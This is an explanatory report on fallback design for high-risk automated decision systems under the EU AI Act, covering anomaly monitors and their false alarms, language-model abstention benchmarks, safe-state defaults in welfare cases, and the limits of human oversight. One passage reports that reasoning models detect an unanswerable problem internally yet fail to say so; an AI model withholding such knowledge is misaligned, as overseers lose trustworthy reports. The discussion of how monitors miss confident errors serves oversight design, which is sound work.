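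These theorems rule out a general guarantee, but they don't show that a given detector will miss a given kind of input. Fang and colleagues advise against expecting one detector to work everywhere. A provider should therefore list the abnormal inputs it expects, such as forms from another country or records with a missing month, and test the detector on each.

### An unusual case and a wrong answer are different things

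A model can handle an unusual input correctly. An applicant with no income and eleven children may be unlike anyone in the training data, yet obviously qualify. A model can also be wrong about someone whose form looks ordinary, as it is about the woman with short contracts.

Suppose 100 of 10,000 applications are unusual and the model gets 30 of them wrong. It also gets 2% of the other 9,900 wrong, which is 198. A perfect detector of unusual cases would flag all 100 and catch the 30 mistakes among them. It would also send staff 70 applications that the model had right, and it would miss 198 of the 228 mistakes.

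A confidence threshold would catch only those of the 198 errors where the model gives its wrong answer a low probability. It may also miss an unusual case if the model is confident about it. A monitor that checks for both low confidence and unusual cases catches more failures than one that checks for either alone, but it still misses confident mistakes about ordinary-looking people.

### Why most alarms are false

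Suppose 0.5% of 100,000 cases are abnormal, and a detector catches 95% of them while raising a false alarm on 5% of normal cases. It catches 475 of the 500 abnormal cases but also flags 4,975 of the 99,500 normal ones, so only about 9% of its 5,450 alarms are real.

Cutting the false alarm rate to 1% would leave 1,470 alarms, about a third of them real. For half to be real, the rate would have to be below 0.5%. Staff may also struggle to keep checking carefully when ten out of eleven alarms are false.

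Real detectors can do much worse. If the scores of normal and abnormal cases follow bell curves of equal width, a detector that catches 95% of abnormal cases with false alarms on 5% of normal ones has an AUROC of about 99%. The table's best ImageNet result for far inputs is 95.7%. By the same calculation, catching 95% of abnormal cases would mean false alarms on about 21% of normal ones, or nearly 22,000 alarms in total. The best result for near inputs is 78.2%, at which the detector would flag about 70% of normal cases. The curves in a real system will differ, but a provider can't assume a false alarm rate of 5% without testing.

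The same detector is more informative when a fault affects many cases. If a supplier changes a data format and 20% of cases become abnormal, the detector will raise 19,000 real alarms and 4,000 false ones. The share of cases that trigger an alarm rises from about 5% to 23%, which is good reason to stop the whole system even before anyone has checked a file.

An office that processes 1,000 applications a day would normally get about 55 alarms, and would rarely get more than 76 by chance alone. A provider could therefore set the system to stop when the daily count exceeds 76. A new income limit would not trigger this stop, because the applications would look the same as before.

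### Do language models know when to decline?

A provider might rely on a language model to say when it can't answer, instead of adding a separate monitor. *AbstentionBench* (Kirichenko, Ibrahim and colleagues, 2025) tested 20 models on 20 sets of questions, including more than 35,000 that have no definite answer. Some of these rest on a false premise, and others leave out a necessary fact, such as a dog's weight in a question about its dose of medicine.

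On one medical dataset, models almost never declined to answer when they should have. Larger models were hardly better than smaller ones. Extra training in step-by-step reasoning reduced correct abstentions by 24% on average, and the models often gave a definite answer even after expressing doubt in their reasoning. *Answering the Unanswerable Is to Err Knowingly* (2025) found that reasoning models have an internal signal that a problem is unsolvable but fail to report it. Kirichenko and colleagues found that a carefully written instruction helped. Another language model judged whether each answer counted as declining, and it agreed with people only 88% of the time.

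Those models are now old, and newer ones do much better on questions of fact. *AA-Omniscience* (Jackson, Keating and colleagues, 2025) asked models 6,000 difficult questions and told them that declining was better than being wrong. The score is the percentage of right answers minus the percentage of wrong ones, so declining counts as zero. In November 2025 only three models scored above zero, and the best, Claude 4.1 Opus, reached 4.8. Artificial Analysis' *AA-Omniscience v1.1*, a harder version from October 2026, lists Claude Fable 5.2 at 67.

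Most of that progress comes from models answering more questions correctly. Fable 5.2 answers 79% correctly, so its score of 67 means that it answers about 12% wrongly. It gives a wrong answer, rather than declining, on more than half of the questions it doesn't answer correctly. Gemini 4 Carbon has the lowest such rate, at 4%. The most accurate model isn't the one that declines most reliably, so a provider choosing a model for a high-risk system should check both accuracy and this rate.

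A model that knows more can also be less likely to hold back when it doesn't know an answer. On the older version of the test, Artificial Analysis (2026) found that Claude Fable 5.1 answered more questions correctly than Fable 5. But it gave wrong answers to 72.6% of the questions it didn't get right, compared with 63.6% for Fable 5. The two effects cancelled out, so the models had the same overall score.

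Declining too often is also a failure. In *KGHaluBench* (2026), GPT-5-Mini and Claude Sonnet 4 each declined about half of the questions. A benefits office using such a model would hand most of the difficult work back to its staff.

A model may decline to answer because the question is faulty or too hard for it. *Training Language Models to Fail Gracefully* (2026) points out that AbstentionBench doesn't separate the two cases. They need different fallbacks, since an application with a missing payslip should go back to the applicant and a difficult one should go to a case worker.

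In *Two Axes of LLM Abstention*, Wagner (2026) tested the usual confidence score on five fairly small models. It was a moderately good sign of whether an answer was right, but little better than chance at detecting questions with no answer (AUROC between 0.54 and 0.67). Classifiers that read the models' internal activity detected these questions with an AUROC of at least 0.97, though much of this probably came from the questions' wording, because a simple word count reached 0.87. On questions from real users, some with false premises, the classifiers dropped to between 0.69 and 0.78, while confidence was still close to chance.

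Wagner then set two thresholds, one for each problem. On the 8-billion-parameter model, this policy met both error limits and kept 75% of the correct answers, compared with 31% for a single confidence threshold. But one of the limits allowed up to 50% wrong answers, which no employment agency could accept.

Developers can also train a model to decline instead of applying a threshold from outside. Zhang, Wang and colleagues found that a good outside score picked out wrong answers just as well as a model trained to decline. The model trained to decline did better overall mainly because the training had improved its answers. In their tests, a model trained only for accuracy and then given an outside threshold had a risk on average 1.5 to 9.4 percentage points lower than that of three models trained to decline, at the same coverage.

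An outside threshold is also easier to control. The provider can adjust it when the acceptable risk changes, whereas the coverage of one of the trained models barely changed even after retraining with different rewards.

### Who gets the remaining errors and delays

Declining to decide some cases can lower a system's average error rate but raise it for one group. *Selective Classification Can Magnify Disparities Across Groups* (2020) calls this an "insidious failure mode" because the average still looks good.

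Suppose 100 of 1,000 applicants have short contracts. The model gets 20 of them wrong, and 45 of the other 900. The agency then lets it decline the 20% of cases in each group where it is least certain. In the larger group, it still decides 720 cases and gets seven wrong, so the error rate falls from 5% to about 1%. But the model is confident about most of its mistakes on short contracts, so 18 of its 80 remaining decisions there are wrong. The overall error rate falls from 6.5% to 3.1%, while the rate for people on short contracts rises from 20% to 22.5%.

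The two groups in this example have the same coverage, so comparing coverage would not reveal the problem. *The Margin Knows the Background* (2026) proves that groups have equal coverage at every threshold only if the confidence score is statistically independent of group membership. It also notes that equal coverage doesn't mean equal accuracy.

A model may instead decline more often for one group. *Unequal Uncertainty* (2025) cites several studies in which uncertainty was concentrated in under-represented groups. *Knowing When to Defer* (2025) examined models that predict how well school pupils will answer questions. When the threshold was set so that the models declined 20% of cases overall, they declined 19% to 22% for girls, boys and pupils of unspecified gender, but 15% to 18% for younger pupils and 22% to 29% for older ones. The paper attributes the age difference to how hard the predictions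 are, and so does not class it as unfair.

That argument is less convincing when declining to decide makes people wait. If the software decides in one day and a case worker in 15, a group with 29% of its cases handed over waits about five days on average, and a group with 15% handed over waits about three. The second group gets its money sooner even if every decision is correct.

A provider can set a separate threshold for each group, but it then has to know which group each person belongs to, and the agency may not hold that information or be allowed to use it. *Classification with abstention but without disparities* (Schreuder and Chzhen, 2021) describes a way to adjust an existing classifier, without new labelled cases, so that it meets limits on both disparities and how often it declines. Such methods protect only the groups that someone has defined. *Towards Provably Fair Machine Learning*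 (2026) notes that evaluations typically cover only broad groups, which would rarely include "people on short contracts". According to *Selective Classification Can Magnify Disparities Across Groups*, it is better to start with a classifier that is equally accurate for all groups before it declines any cases, because declining can then work well for everyone.

### Setting and recording the threshold

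The provider should decide how much risk is acceptable before it sees the results, as Article 9(8) of the AI Act requires for test metrics and probability thresholds. It then needs three sets of labelled cases in addition to the training data: one to calibrate the score, one to choose the threshold and one to check the result. Using the same cases twice makes the risk look lower than it is. The provider should compare the upper bound with its limit, so in the agency's example it would use 2.6% rather than 1.6%.

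A threshold is valid only for the model it was set on, so an update that improves the model can make an old threshold unsafe. Zhang, Wang and colleagues found that training a model to be more accurate often made its own confidence signals less informative, although refitting a separate confidence estimator largely solved this.

Neither trigger catches mistakes the system makes with high confidence, so the deployer should also send staff a random sample of the cases that raised no alarm. If case workers check 300 of these a month and find no errors, the error rate among such cases is probably below 1%.

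The technical documentation under Article 11 is a natural place to record the threshold, together with:

- the version of the model and the score the threshold applies to
- the error limit or costs behind it, and who approved them
- the number, dates and source of the labelled cases
- the coverage, errors and upper bound, overall and for each group
- the expected number of alarms, and the number at which the whole system stops.

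A deployer that can change the threshold needs the risk–coverage table in the instructions for use. A manager with a growing backlog will want to send fewer files to staff. In the agency's table, cutting referrals from 300 to 150 per 1,000 applications leads to 12 more wrong decisions. The manager should record that number, the date and the reason for the change.

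## What is a safe state for a system that only makes decisions?

An alarm can signal when the employment agency's software should stop making decisions, but the applicants still need an answer. Stopping a metal press interrupts production without hurting anyone, whereas stopping a benefits system leaves people without the money they live on. Delay and refusal are also outcomes in credit, asylum and exam grading. AESIA recognises this in its promotion example, where the provider measures how long each evaluation takes so that a slow calculation doesn't make an employee lose a place in the ranking.

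Under Article 14 of the AI Act, the stop function must bring even a system that only makes decisions to a "safe state". In practice, this means choosing a default for what happens to each person while the system can't be trusted.

### Six possible defaults

The simplest default is to hold the case until the system works again. This suits an application for a parking permit or a loan for a new kitchen. For someone with no income, a hold has the same effect as a refusal, but with no decision to appeal against. A hold can also turn into an approval. Under the EU's Services Directive, a business's application for an authorisation generally counts as approved once the authority misses its deadline.

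If a person already has a benefit, a permit or an overdraft, the organisation can keep the last valid decision in force. That decision must date from before the fault began. It may be wrong for someone whose income has just fallen. First-time applicants have no earlier decision, so the organisation cannot use this default for them.

A provisional grant gives people what they asked for, subject to a later check. It protects everyone who is entitled, but some people who aren't entitled will spend money they then have to repay. It works badly for new loans, because a lender can't easily recover money the borrower has spent, and a borrower who can't afford the loan is worse off too.

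A provisional refusal protects the budget and puts the burden on applicants. At the very least, they should keep their place in the queue, and the time limit for an appeal shouldn't start yet, because nobody has properly assessed their case.

A published rule, such as order of arrival, an income limit or a lottery, can replace the model for a while. Anyone can check that the organisation followed it, though it ignores details such as urgency. The organisation should publish the rule before anything fails, because officials who choose it afterwards may already know who will gain.

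The last option is to pass the case to staff. How well this works depends on how many staff there are and how reliably they decide. It is also incomplete as a default, because the case is still on hold while it waits for a case worker. The agency has to pick one of the other five options for that period.

### Choosing a default

The choice of safe state depends mainly on which mistake the organisation can undo. An agency that wrongly suspends someone's payments can pay the arrears later, but it can't undo an eviction in the meantime. It can reclaim an overpayment, though a person on a low income may take years to repay it.

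It also matters who bears the cost of a mistake. If the agency wrongly pays out €1,600, all taxpayers share the cost, but a claimant who wrongly loses that amount may have no other money. An organisation that must pay for its own fault also has a reason to fix it quickly.

A default needs an end date, as a machine's safe state does. A hold on a payment may be harmless for three days but cause the recipient to miss rent if it lasts three weeks. The plan should therefore name a second default and the day it takes effect, for example a provisional payment after a five-day hold. Where the law sets a deadline for the decision, the second default has to start before that deadline.

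A default that looks harmless for each person can still be unacceptable if it treats people unequally. For example, if a fault affects only CVs in one file format, holding those CVs puts the applicants who sent them behind everyone else. An employer can avoid this by extending the deadline for all candidates.

People also need to know that the system has failed, which default applies to them and for how long. Someone who knows that a payment is provisional can try to put part of it aside. Article 26(11) of the AI Act requires deployers to tell people when a listed high-risk system is used in decisions about them, but not to tell them when it has failed.

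### Pay everyone or suspend everyone?

Suppose a fault affects 1,000 people who already receive €800 a month, and the repair will take two months. Past checks suggest that 90% of the claims are valid, but the agency can't tell which. If it pays everyone, €160,000 goes to 100 people who aren't entitled to it. If it suspends all payments, it withholds €1.44 million from the 900 people who are entitled to it.

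These two amounts are not directly comparable, because the agency can recover some of the first and will eventually pay out the second. If it recovers half of the overpayments, it loses €80,000. The 900 people get their money two months late, so their loss is the loan charges, late fees and hardship caused by the delay. Suspension is the cheaper default only if that loss averages less than about €89 per person (€80,000 divided by 900). A short-term loan to cover €1,600 of rent and food could easily cost more.

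The result depends heavily on the share of valid claims. Paying everyone is better when the cost of delay per entitled person exceeds the value in the last column of the table.

| Valid claims | Lost if the agency pays everyone and recovers half | Withheld from entitled people if it suspends everyone | Break-even cost of delay |
|---|---|---|---|
| 90% | €80,000 | €1,440,000 | €89 |
| 75% | €200,000 | €1,200,000 | €267 |
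| 60% | €320,000 | €960,000 | €533 |
| 40% | €480,000 | €640,000 | €1,200 |

The calculation does not include the distress of people who have to repay. If the agency wrote off all the overpayments to spare them, the break-even cost in the first row would double to €178, which is still low for two months without income.

At a border, by contrast, the safe state can be to hold everyone. Suppose a system that compares travellers' faces with a list of people barred from entry fails while 1,000 travellers are arriving, two of whom are on the list. Holding everyone for two hours until officers have checked them costs the other 998 about €40,000, if an hour of waiting is worth €20. If the officers let everyone through, the police may never find the two who are barred. At €100,000 per wrongful entry, that costs €200,000.

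Holding everyone is therefore the better default, even though a larger share of people are entitled than in the benefits example. The wait is short and a wrongful entry is hard to undo. But the advantage disappears after about ten hours, when the cost of waiting also reaches €200,000. The border authority therefore needs a second default for longer outages.

A traveller who asks for asylum needs different treatment because sending a refugee back could lead to imprisonment or death, and no benefit elsewhere can make up for that. EU law generally lets asylum applicants stay while the authority examines their claims. Putting the decision on hold is acceptable if the applicant can stay and has somewhere to live in the meantime.

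### Suspending first and asking later

Britain's tax authority, HM Revenue & Customs (HMRC), suspended payments by default when it used travel records to look for people who had moved abroad but still received child benefit. According to the National Audit Office's *HMRC’s use of travel data to tackle fraud and error* (2026), HMRC stopped 23,794 payments between August and October 2025 and asked the families to prove they lived in the UK. HMRC says staff made each suspension by hand, so this wasn't an automated decision, but the data match had flagged the families.

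The match had known gaps. It could flag someone who had cancelled a trip at the last minute, or who had flown out and come back by ferry. In a pilot the year before, experienced staff had first removed anyone whose payroll records showed a continuing job in the UK. For the wider rollout, HMRC had only temporary staff. It judged the payroll check too difficult for them and moved it to the end of the process.

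In the pilot, 61% of the suspended families were ineligible, which HMRC took as support for suspending payments immediately. Marks (2026), HMRC's chief executive, told Parliament in September that about 14,400 of the 23,700 closed cases in the rollout, or 61%, were eligible. Some of the difference may come from HMRC's later decision to accept confirmation by telephone. In Northern Ireland, where many people fly out and return through the Irish Republic, 744 of 826 families (90%) were eligible, the same share as in the worked example.

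HMRC apologised and backdated the payments. When it brought back a simpler payroll check, it reinstated 5,327 payments by mid-November, so a fairly easy way of sorting the cases had been available all along. But HMRC had chosen to stop payments by default without measuring how long families went without them, and it couldn't tell the National Audit Office how long reinstatement took on average.

Since March 2026, HMRC has given people a month to prove their eligibility before it suspends their child benefit. The benefit for one child is £27.05 a week, so an extra month costs about £117. Paying an extra month to all 9,300 ineligible families in the first rollout would have cost about £1.1 million if each had one child and HMRC recovered nothing. HMRC estimates that the rollout saved £60 million.

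The notice period doesn't seem to have made the checks useless. Marks reports that almost half of the first 650 or so cases closed under the new process were ineligible. The final share may be higher, because in the first rollout HMRC closed most of the eligible cases months before the ineligible ones.

An office's own delay can trigger a suspension, as happened in New Zealand. Since March 2026 the Ministry of Social Development has had to check about 330,000 people a year, and it suspends payments to anyone who doesn't return a form in time, according to News Wire's *Winter energy payment error was raised inside MSD in April* (2026). News Wire's *Ministers told Parliament no benefits were cut* (2026) reports that staff couldn't keep up with the paperwork, so the ministry wrongly suspended some people's benefits. The ministry admits in *Findings of review into suspension of some payments*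 (2026) that it underestimated the work.

A safer rule would stop the countdown when a form arrives, so that a backlog delays the check instead of the payment. Staff also need a quick way to report that a default is hurting people. A gap in the same law led the ministry to stop some pensioners' winter energy payments. A staff member asked about it on 30 April, two days after the season's payments began, but senior leaders didn't learn the full extent until 13 August.

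### Carrying on despite doubts

An Australian welfare system kept cancelling benefits for almost ten months after lawyers questioned whether it was lawful. The system, the Targeted Compliance Framework, penalises job seekers who repeatedly miss appointments or other compulsory tasks. The Commonwealth Ombudsman's *Automation in the Targeted Compliance Framework* (2025) explains that an official decided whether the person had a reasonable excuse and entered the answer. If the official found none, the software cancelled the payment automatically. The software followed fixed rules and used no learned model.

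In April 2022 Parliament changed the law so that officials "may", rather than "must", cancel a payment. Although they now had to consider whether cancellation was the right response, for example when someone had missed a morning appointment but turned up later that day, nobody changed the software.

The department's outside lawyers raised the problem in September 2023. Two months earlier, a Royal Commission had reported on Robodebt, which used automated calculations to demand repayment of welfare debts that many people didn't owe. The department received draft legal advice in March 2024 and paused the cancellations on 4 July. The unlawful cancellations affected 964 people between the change in the law and the pause.

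The Commonwealth Ombudsman concluded that the department had passed the risk to job seekers instead of taking it on itself. The Ombudsman did not decide whether the department should have stopped in September 2023, but considered that it knew enough to act once it had the draft advice. This seems generous to the department, because continuing the payments would have cost so little. The Ombudsman's later report, *Fairness in the Targeted Compliance Framework* (2025), counts 985 cancellations over 27 months, and the people repaid so far received about A$1,445 each. If the cancellations were spread evenly, a pause would have put roughly A$53,000 a month at risk. This figure excludes any effect of removing a penalty meant to make people attend.

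Each cancellation left a job seeker without income for four weeks and meant they had to reapply. By December 2025, 17 months after the pause, 604 people had got their money back. The Commonwealth Ombudsman still found the remedy unfair, because people who wanted compensation for further losses had to find old records to correct the department's mistake. First Nations people made up 46% of those affected but only 16% of those using the employment service. The report recommends giving job seekers ideally five days to respond before an automatic suspension, which is shorter than the month HMRC allows.

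The Department of Employment and Workplace Relations didn't announce the pause at the time, and another 45 people had their payments cancelled automatically under a different section of the law. But the pause has proved easy to sustain. In its *Update on work to return the Targeted Compliance Framework to lawful administration*, the department says that paused powers will resume only when its decision-making and IT work lawfully. Two of them restarted on 26 October 2026, and the department expects the rest to follow in early 2027. It could take more than two years because people kept their payments in the meantime, whereas it could hardly have left payments cancelled for that long while it checked the law.

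### England's exam grades in 2020

When the pandemic forced schools to cancel exams in 2020, the UK's exam regulators used statistical models to award grades. Teachers estimated each student's grade and ranked the students in each subject, and the regulators then adjusted the results (Office for Statistics Regulation, 2020). In England, the regulator Ofqual used a model to predict how many of each grade a school should get, mainly from its past results and its current students' earlier attainment, and gave out those grades in rank order. In larger classes, the teachers' estimates had no effect. A student at a school with no recent top grades could therefore miss out on one, however good her work was.

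The model lowered about 39% of the teachers' estimates for A-levels, the exams that decide university places. Ofqual published the results on 13 August. Four days later it switched to the teachers' estimates, except where the model's grade was higher. The Royal Statistical Society's *RSS welcomes the publication of OSR’s review* says the regulators had to abandon their algorithms because of "significant inconsistencies" in the results.

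Ofqual could not have held back the results for long, because universities needed them to fill their autumn places. The teachers' estimates could replace the model's results within days only because schools had already submitted one for every student. Collecting the estimates after the model failed would have taken weeks.

The estimates also had errors, mostly on the generous side. The share of A-level entries with one of the top two grades rose from about a quarter in 2019 to nearly two-fifths. The switch helped the students whom the model had marked down, but it left some universities with more successful applicants than places. Students from other years also had to compete with inflated grades, which Ofqual had used the model to prevent.

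Choosing the fallback earlier would have avoided some of the damage. Scotland had dropped its model on 11 August, two days before England published its results. By the time Ofqual did the same, some students had already lost their university places. Ofqual could have defined failure in the spring, for example as too many students falling two grades below their teachers' estimates, and tested for it before results day.

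The other nations' models would not have helped as a backup. The Office for Statistics Regulation's *Ensuring statistical models command public confidence* found that the four approaches differed in detail but were based on similar overall concepts. All four nations dropped their models within a week of one another.

### Is "safe state" the wrong concept?

Stopping a press before it crushes a hand is in everyone's interest. But in a benefits office, the claimant's interest conflicts with the taxpayer's, and in hiring, applicants compete for the same job. Someone could fairly object that no state is safe when every outcome harms somebody, and that calling one "safe" makes a decision about who should suffer look like a technical setting.

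However, a safe state in the engineering sense doesn't have to be harmless, as long as the risk stays acceptable for the stated time. AESIA similarly advises providers to design "benign" failures, meaning failures that are less bad than the alternatives. The term remains useful if the plan specifies who bears the harm and until when, as in "payments continue for up to two months and the agency bears any overpayment". A plan that only says "the system enters safe mode" is inadequate because it specifies neither.

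The objection is stronger on who should choose the default. A provider can build software that holds, pays or refuses claims, but it has no authority to decide that claimants should bear a loss instead of taxpayers. That decision belongs to the law or, within its limits, to the deployer. The provider should therefore offer the default as a setting, explain its effects in the instructions and make sure the deployer has chosen one before the system goes live.

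Some decision systems have no safe state. Software that ranks emergency calls, which the AI Act also lists as high-risk, cannot put a caller with chest pain on hold, refuse the call provisionally or reuse an earlier decision. Ranking has to continue after a failure, as an aircraft's flight controls must, so the emergency service needs a fallback that can rank the next call immediately.

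## Can a person serve as the backup?

When the software that ranks emergency calls fails, the call handlers can rank the calls themselves. Staff are also the last resort in most of the other fallback plans described so far. In engineering terms, a person who takes over is another channel, which is useful as a backup only if it has enough capacity, can do the job and doesn't repeat the main system's mistakes. People sometimes meet these conditions, but an organisation shouldn't assume, without testing, that its own staff do.

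### Too many files at once

A human fallback tends to be most overloaded when it is most needed, because a single fault sends many cases to staff at once. For example, a benefits system might handle 10,000 cases a day and refer 2% of them, or 200, to a team that can deal with 300. If a change in a supplier's data format raises that share to 12%, the team receives 1,200 cases a day and its backlog grows by 900 a day. Remote operators of driverless cars face the same kind of surge in an outage.

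If the repair takes five days, 4,500 cases are waiting by the end, and the last will wait another 15 working days. Clearing the backlog takes far longer, because the team can handle only 100 more cases a day than normally arrive. The table shows how extra capacity would help, assuming the reserve staff stay until the backlog is gone.

| Cases staff can handle per day | Backlog after a five-day fault | Working days to clear it |
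|---|---|---|
| 300 | 4,500 | 45 |
| 400 | 4,000 | 20 |
| 600 | 3,000 | 7.5 |
| 1,200 | 0 | 0 |

At ten minutes per file, 300 files take 50 hours, or a day's work for about seven people. Three more people would barely reduce the backlog during the fault, but they would double the team's spare capacity afterwards, which would cut the recovery from nine weeks to four.

Without a reserve, a manager may tell staff to work faster. If the same seven people had to finish 1,200 files a day, they would have two and a half minutes for each, enough to approve the model's suggestion but hardly enough to check it. Ben Green, who studies government algorithms at the University of Michigan, says in Hindi's *Green* (2025) that human overseers are often "on a tight schedule" with many cases to review.

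The manager could also change the threshold so that fewer cases reach staff, but the model would then decide more cases using the faulty data. *Counterfactual, Per-Decision Bias Auditing for Automated Hiring* (2026) reports that a threshold worked poorly on data unlike the data used to set it, so the number of referrals in testing may be a bad guide to how many staff are needed.

No such team could cover a complete outage. Reading all 10,000 files each day would take nearly 240 people working full days, and no agency keeps that many in reserve.

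### How quickly can a driver take over?

A driver in an automated car is always there but may not be ready to take over. Researchers measure takeover time, roughly the time between the car's request and the driver taking control. *Towards Safe and Comfortable Vehicle Control Transitions* (2025), a review, found an average of 2.72 seconds across studies, with individual study averages ranging from 0.69 to 19.79 seconds.

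The UN rules for automated lane keeping normally give drivers at least ten seconds before the car starts to stop by itself. That is much longer than 2.72 seconds, but the average driver in the slowest study needed almost twice those ten seconds. At 130 km/h, a car would travel 98 metres in 2.72 seconds and 715 metres in the time that driver needed. The review also cites an analysis of 1,143 takeovers reported by four manufacturers, whose averages ranged from 0.83 to 3.10 seconds. Many of those drivers were presumably testing the cars and watching the road, so commuters may be slower. Results from real cars can also differ substantially from those in simulators.

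Earlier warnings help, although drivers also take longer to respond to them. According to *Predicting Driver Takeover Time in Conditionally Automated Driving* (2021), each additional second of warning generally adds 0.2 to 0.3 seconds to the takeover time. Five more seconds of warning would therefore give the driver about 3.5 to 4 more seconds to deal with the hazard. Tasks that occupy the eyes lengthen takeover times, while listening to something makes little difference. Drivers who take over quickly can still respond badly if they grab the wheel before they understand what is happening.

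### Does using AI make people worse at the task?

The best-known evidence of lost skill comes from colonoscopy, in which a doctor examines the bowel with a camera. *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy* (Budzyń, Romańczyk and colleagues, 2025) studied 19 experienced doctors at four Polish centres. In late 2021, the centres introduced software that marks possible growths on the screen. They used it only on certain dates, so the doctors still did some examinations without it.

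Budzyń and colleagues compared unassisted examinations in the three months before and after the software arrived. Doctors found at least one adenoma, a growth that can become cancer, in 28.4% of 795 examinations before and 22.4% of 648 after. The 95% confidence interval for the fall was 1.6 to 10.5 percentage points, and the result held after adjustment for patients' age and sex. When doctors used the software, they found adenomas in 25.3% of patients. This was also below the original rate, but the difference was not statistically significant after adjustment.

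The study was not randomised, and other things changed at the same time. In the Science Media Centre's *expert reaction to observational study looking at detection rate of precancerous growths*, Venet Osmani, a professor of clinical AI, points out that the number of examinations nearly doubled, from 795 to 1,382, so tired or rushed doctors may have missed more growths. Osmani also doubts that doctors with an average of 27 years' experience would lose a skill in three months. The doctors' total workload may have grown much less, though, since the figures cover only diagnostic examinations, which increased mainly because Poland suspended its screening programme. The centres also took more patients from their waiting lists, who may have differed in ways the adjustment missed.

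A Norwegian trial found no lasting loss of skill. *Learning and deskilling effects of artificial intelligence in colonoscopy among endoscopists* (Pedersen, Mori and colleagues, 2026) followed 13 doctors through 5,013 examinations before, during and after a period with AI. The experienced doctors found a polyp of at least 5 mm in 28.3% of examinations before the AI period and 27.2% after it. Less experienced doctors improved while they had the software, but the trial found no significant change once it was gone. The trial can't rule out a moderate loss, because the confidence interval for the experienced doctors includes a fall to about 23%.

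Pedersen and colleagues suggest that the two studies differ because the Polish doctors were still using AI on other days, whereas the Norwegian ones had stopped. Any loss may be a temporary change of habit. That would be reassuring about doctors' long-term skills but less so about fallbacks, since a sudden outage is much more like one of the Polish days without AI. In a reply to van de Sande, Sleijfer and colleagues (2025) and other correspondents, Budzyń and colleagues describe their own study as hypothesis-generating. The evidence is too limited to predict how much worse a benefits office would do without its software, but it is a good reason to measure the difference.

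### Following wrong advice

Even a capable reviewer may not be independent, because of *automation bias*, the tendency to rely too much on a machine's output. *Trusting the Tool* (2026) distinguishes errors of commission, when people follow wrong advice, from errors of omission, when they overlook a problem that the machine didn't flag.

In *No Thoughts Just AI* (Wilson, Sim and colleagues, 2025), 528 people each had four minutes to choose three of five job candidates. Four candidates had similar qualifications, two of them white and two not, and the fifth was clearly unsuitable. Without AI advice, people favoured neither group. When simulated AI advice strongly favoured one group, they favoured it too, up to 90% of the time. Even people who rated the advice as poor were influenced by it. But because the four candidates were so similar, people could follow the advice without ignoring any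 evidence, so the 90% figure probably overstates how often they would accept an obviously bad recommendation.

Professionals can also follow discriminatory advice from an AI model. In *Understanding the Impact of Human Oversight on Discriminatory Outcomes in AI-Supported Decision-Making*, Gaudeul, Arrigoni and colleagues asked 1,411 human resources and banking staff in Italy and Germany to choose between pairs of applicants. Some got advice from a model that used gender and nationality, and others from one that didn't. The staff were equally likely to follow either model, although the researchers had warned them that the first could lead them to discriminate. They earned more if the applicant they chose performed well, so some may have followed the discriminatory model because they thought it predicted performance better.

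Training people to use AI doesn't reliably solve the problem either. In a trial described in *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians*, 44 doctors in Pakistan who had completed 20 hours of AI training diagnosed six written cases. They could consult recommendations from ChatGPT, and NEJM Clinician reports that about 70% did. For half the doctors, the researchers put errors into three of the six recommendations. Those doctors scored 73.3% on average, compared with 84.9% for the others. The trial had no group without AI, so part of the gap may be because correct advice helped the others. *Cognitive reshaping and resurgence of humanness* cites a study of 223 healthcare professionals that did include a baseline without AI, and wrong advice reduced their accuracy to well below that baseline.

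Automation bias is weaker in other settings. *Survey for Categorising Explainable AI Studies Using Data Analysis Task Frameworks* (2025) found evidence of it in nine studies and none in four. The bias was much weaker or absent when experts did tasks from their own work, perhaps because paid online participants have little reason to check the advice. In *What is Human in Judgment?* (2026), members of the public followed wrong advice in only 9% of trials, and cadets at West Point, the US military academy, were less susceptible. Both groups rejected correct advice more often than they accepted wrong advice.

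Rejecting correct advice also does harm. *From Matching Models to Recruiting Agents* (2026) cites a study of 15 service firms in which managers who overruled a hiring test more often made worse hires on average. A high override rate therefore does not prove that human review works.

The design of the software matters too. In an experiment described in the *International AI Safety Report 2026*, 2,784 people checked AI suggestions and corrected fewer errors when a correction took extra effort. If a case worker can accept a score with one click but has to write a paragraph to change it, the employment agency should expect more wrong scores to go uncorrected.

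### Deciding before seeing the answer

Suppose the agency's model gets 100 applications wrong. A case worker who reads them without seeing the score gets 70 right. A colleague who sees the score first would also have got 70 right alone, but accepts the wrong score on 40 of those and corrects only 30. The share of the model's mistakes that the reviewer misses rises from 30% to 70%. If the model is wrong in 2% of all cases, undetected errors rise from 0.6% to 1.4% of cases. Reviewers who see the score first also agree with the model more often, which a manager could easily mistake for a sign that the model is accurate.

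In a blind review, the case worker records a decision before seeing the model's. *Trusting the Tool* cites evidence that this order reduces over-reliance. If the two decisions differ, a second case worker can read the file, ideally without knowing which decision was the model's. The AI Act's two-person check on biometric matches would also be stronger if neither person knew the other's answer.

Hiding the score isn't always enough. The agency's queue is sorted by score, so a file's position reveals the score, and so does a separate pile for files the monitor has flagged. The agency would have to shuffle the files and mix flagged ones with unflagged ones. Because reading every file would defeat the purpose of the software, the agency could limit blind review to a random sample and the cases where a mistake would do the most harm.

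Blind review also can't remove causes of error that the person and the model share. Both may rely on the same wrong figure from the wages register. An experienced case worker may penalise gaps between jobs as heavily as the model does, and refuse the woman with short contracts even without seeing her score. A reviewer from another office, or one who phones her, is more likely to notice the mistake.

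### Does a human check make bad systems acceptable?

In *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms* (2021), Green examined 40 policies that require people to oversee government algorithms. The first flaw is that people mostly can't provide the oversight these policies require. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) describes a 2019 experiment by Green in which people read pretrial case files with or without an algorithm's risk score. The score didn't make their decisions more accurate, and in some conditions it widened racial disparities.

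The second flaw follows from the first. If the human check doesn't work, the requirement gives a false sense of security, and a government can use it to justify an algorithm that would otherwise be unacceptable. Vendors and agencies can then blame the reviewer for mistakes that no reviewer was likely to catch. Before agencies adopt an algorithm, Green wants them to justify using it at all and to show evidence that the proposed oversight works.

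Critics of this view reply that people do catch errors under the right conditions. An article in The Parliament Magazine describes child welfare staff who corrected wrong algorithmic advice, though it accepts that oversight often fails and argues that the AI Act should require it to be tested. The experiments support Green's warning against assuming that oversight works, but they don't show that it can't work. Giving overseers time, authority and information that the model lacks probably matters more than giving them a course about AI, since the doctors in Pakistan had taken one.

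Article 14 of the AI Act requires providers to enable overseers to remain aware of automation bias, but people can know about a bias and still have it. *Automation Bias in the AI Act* (2025) adds that the bias is hard to prove where people disagree on the right answer, as with fairness in hiring. It concludes that expert testimony is the only workable proof for now.

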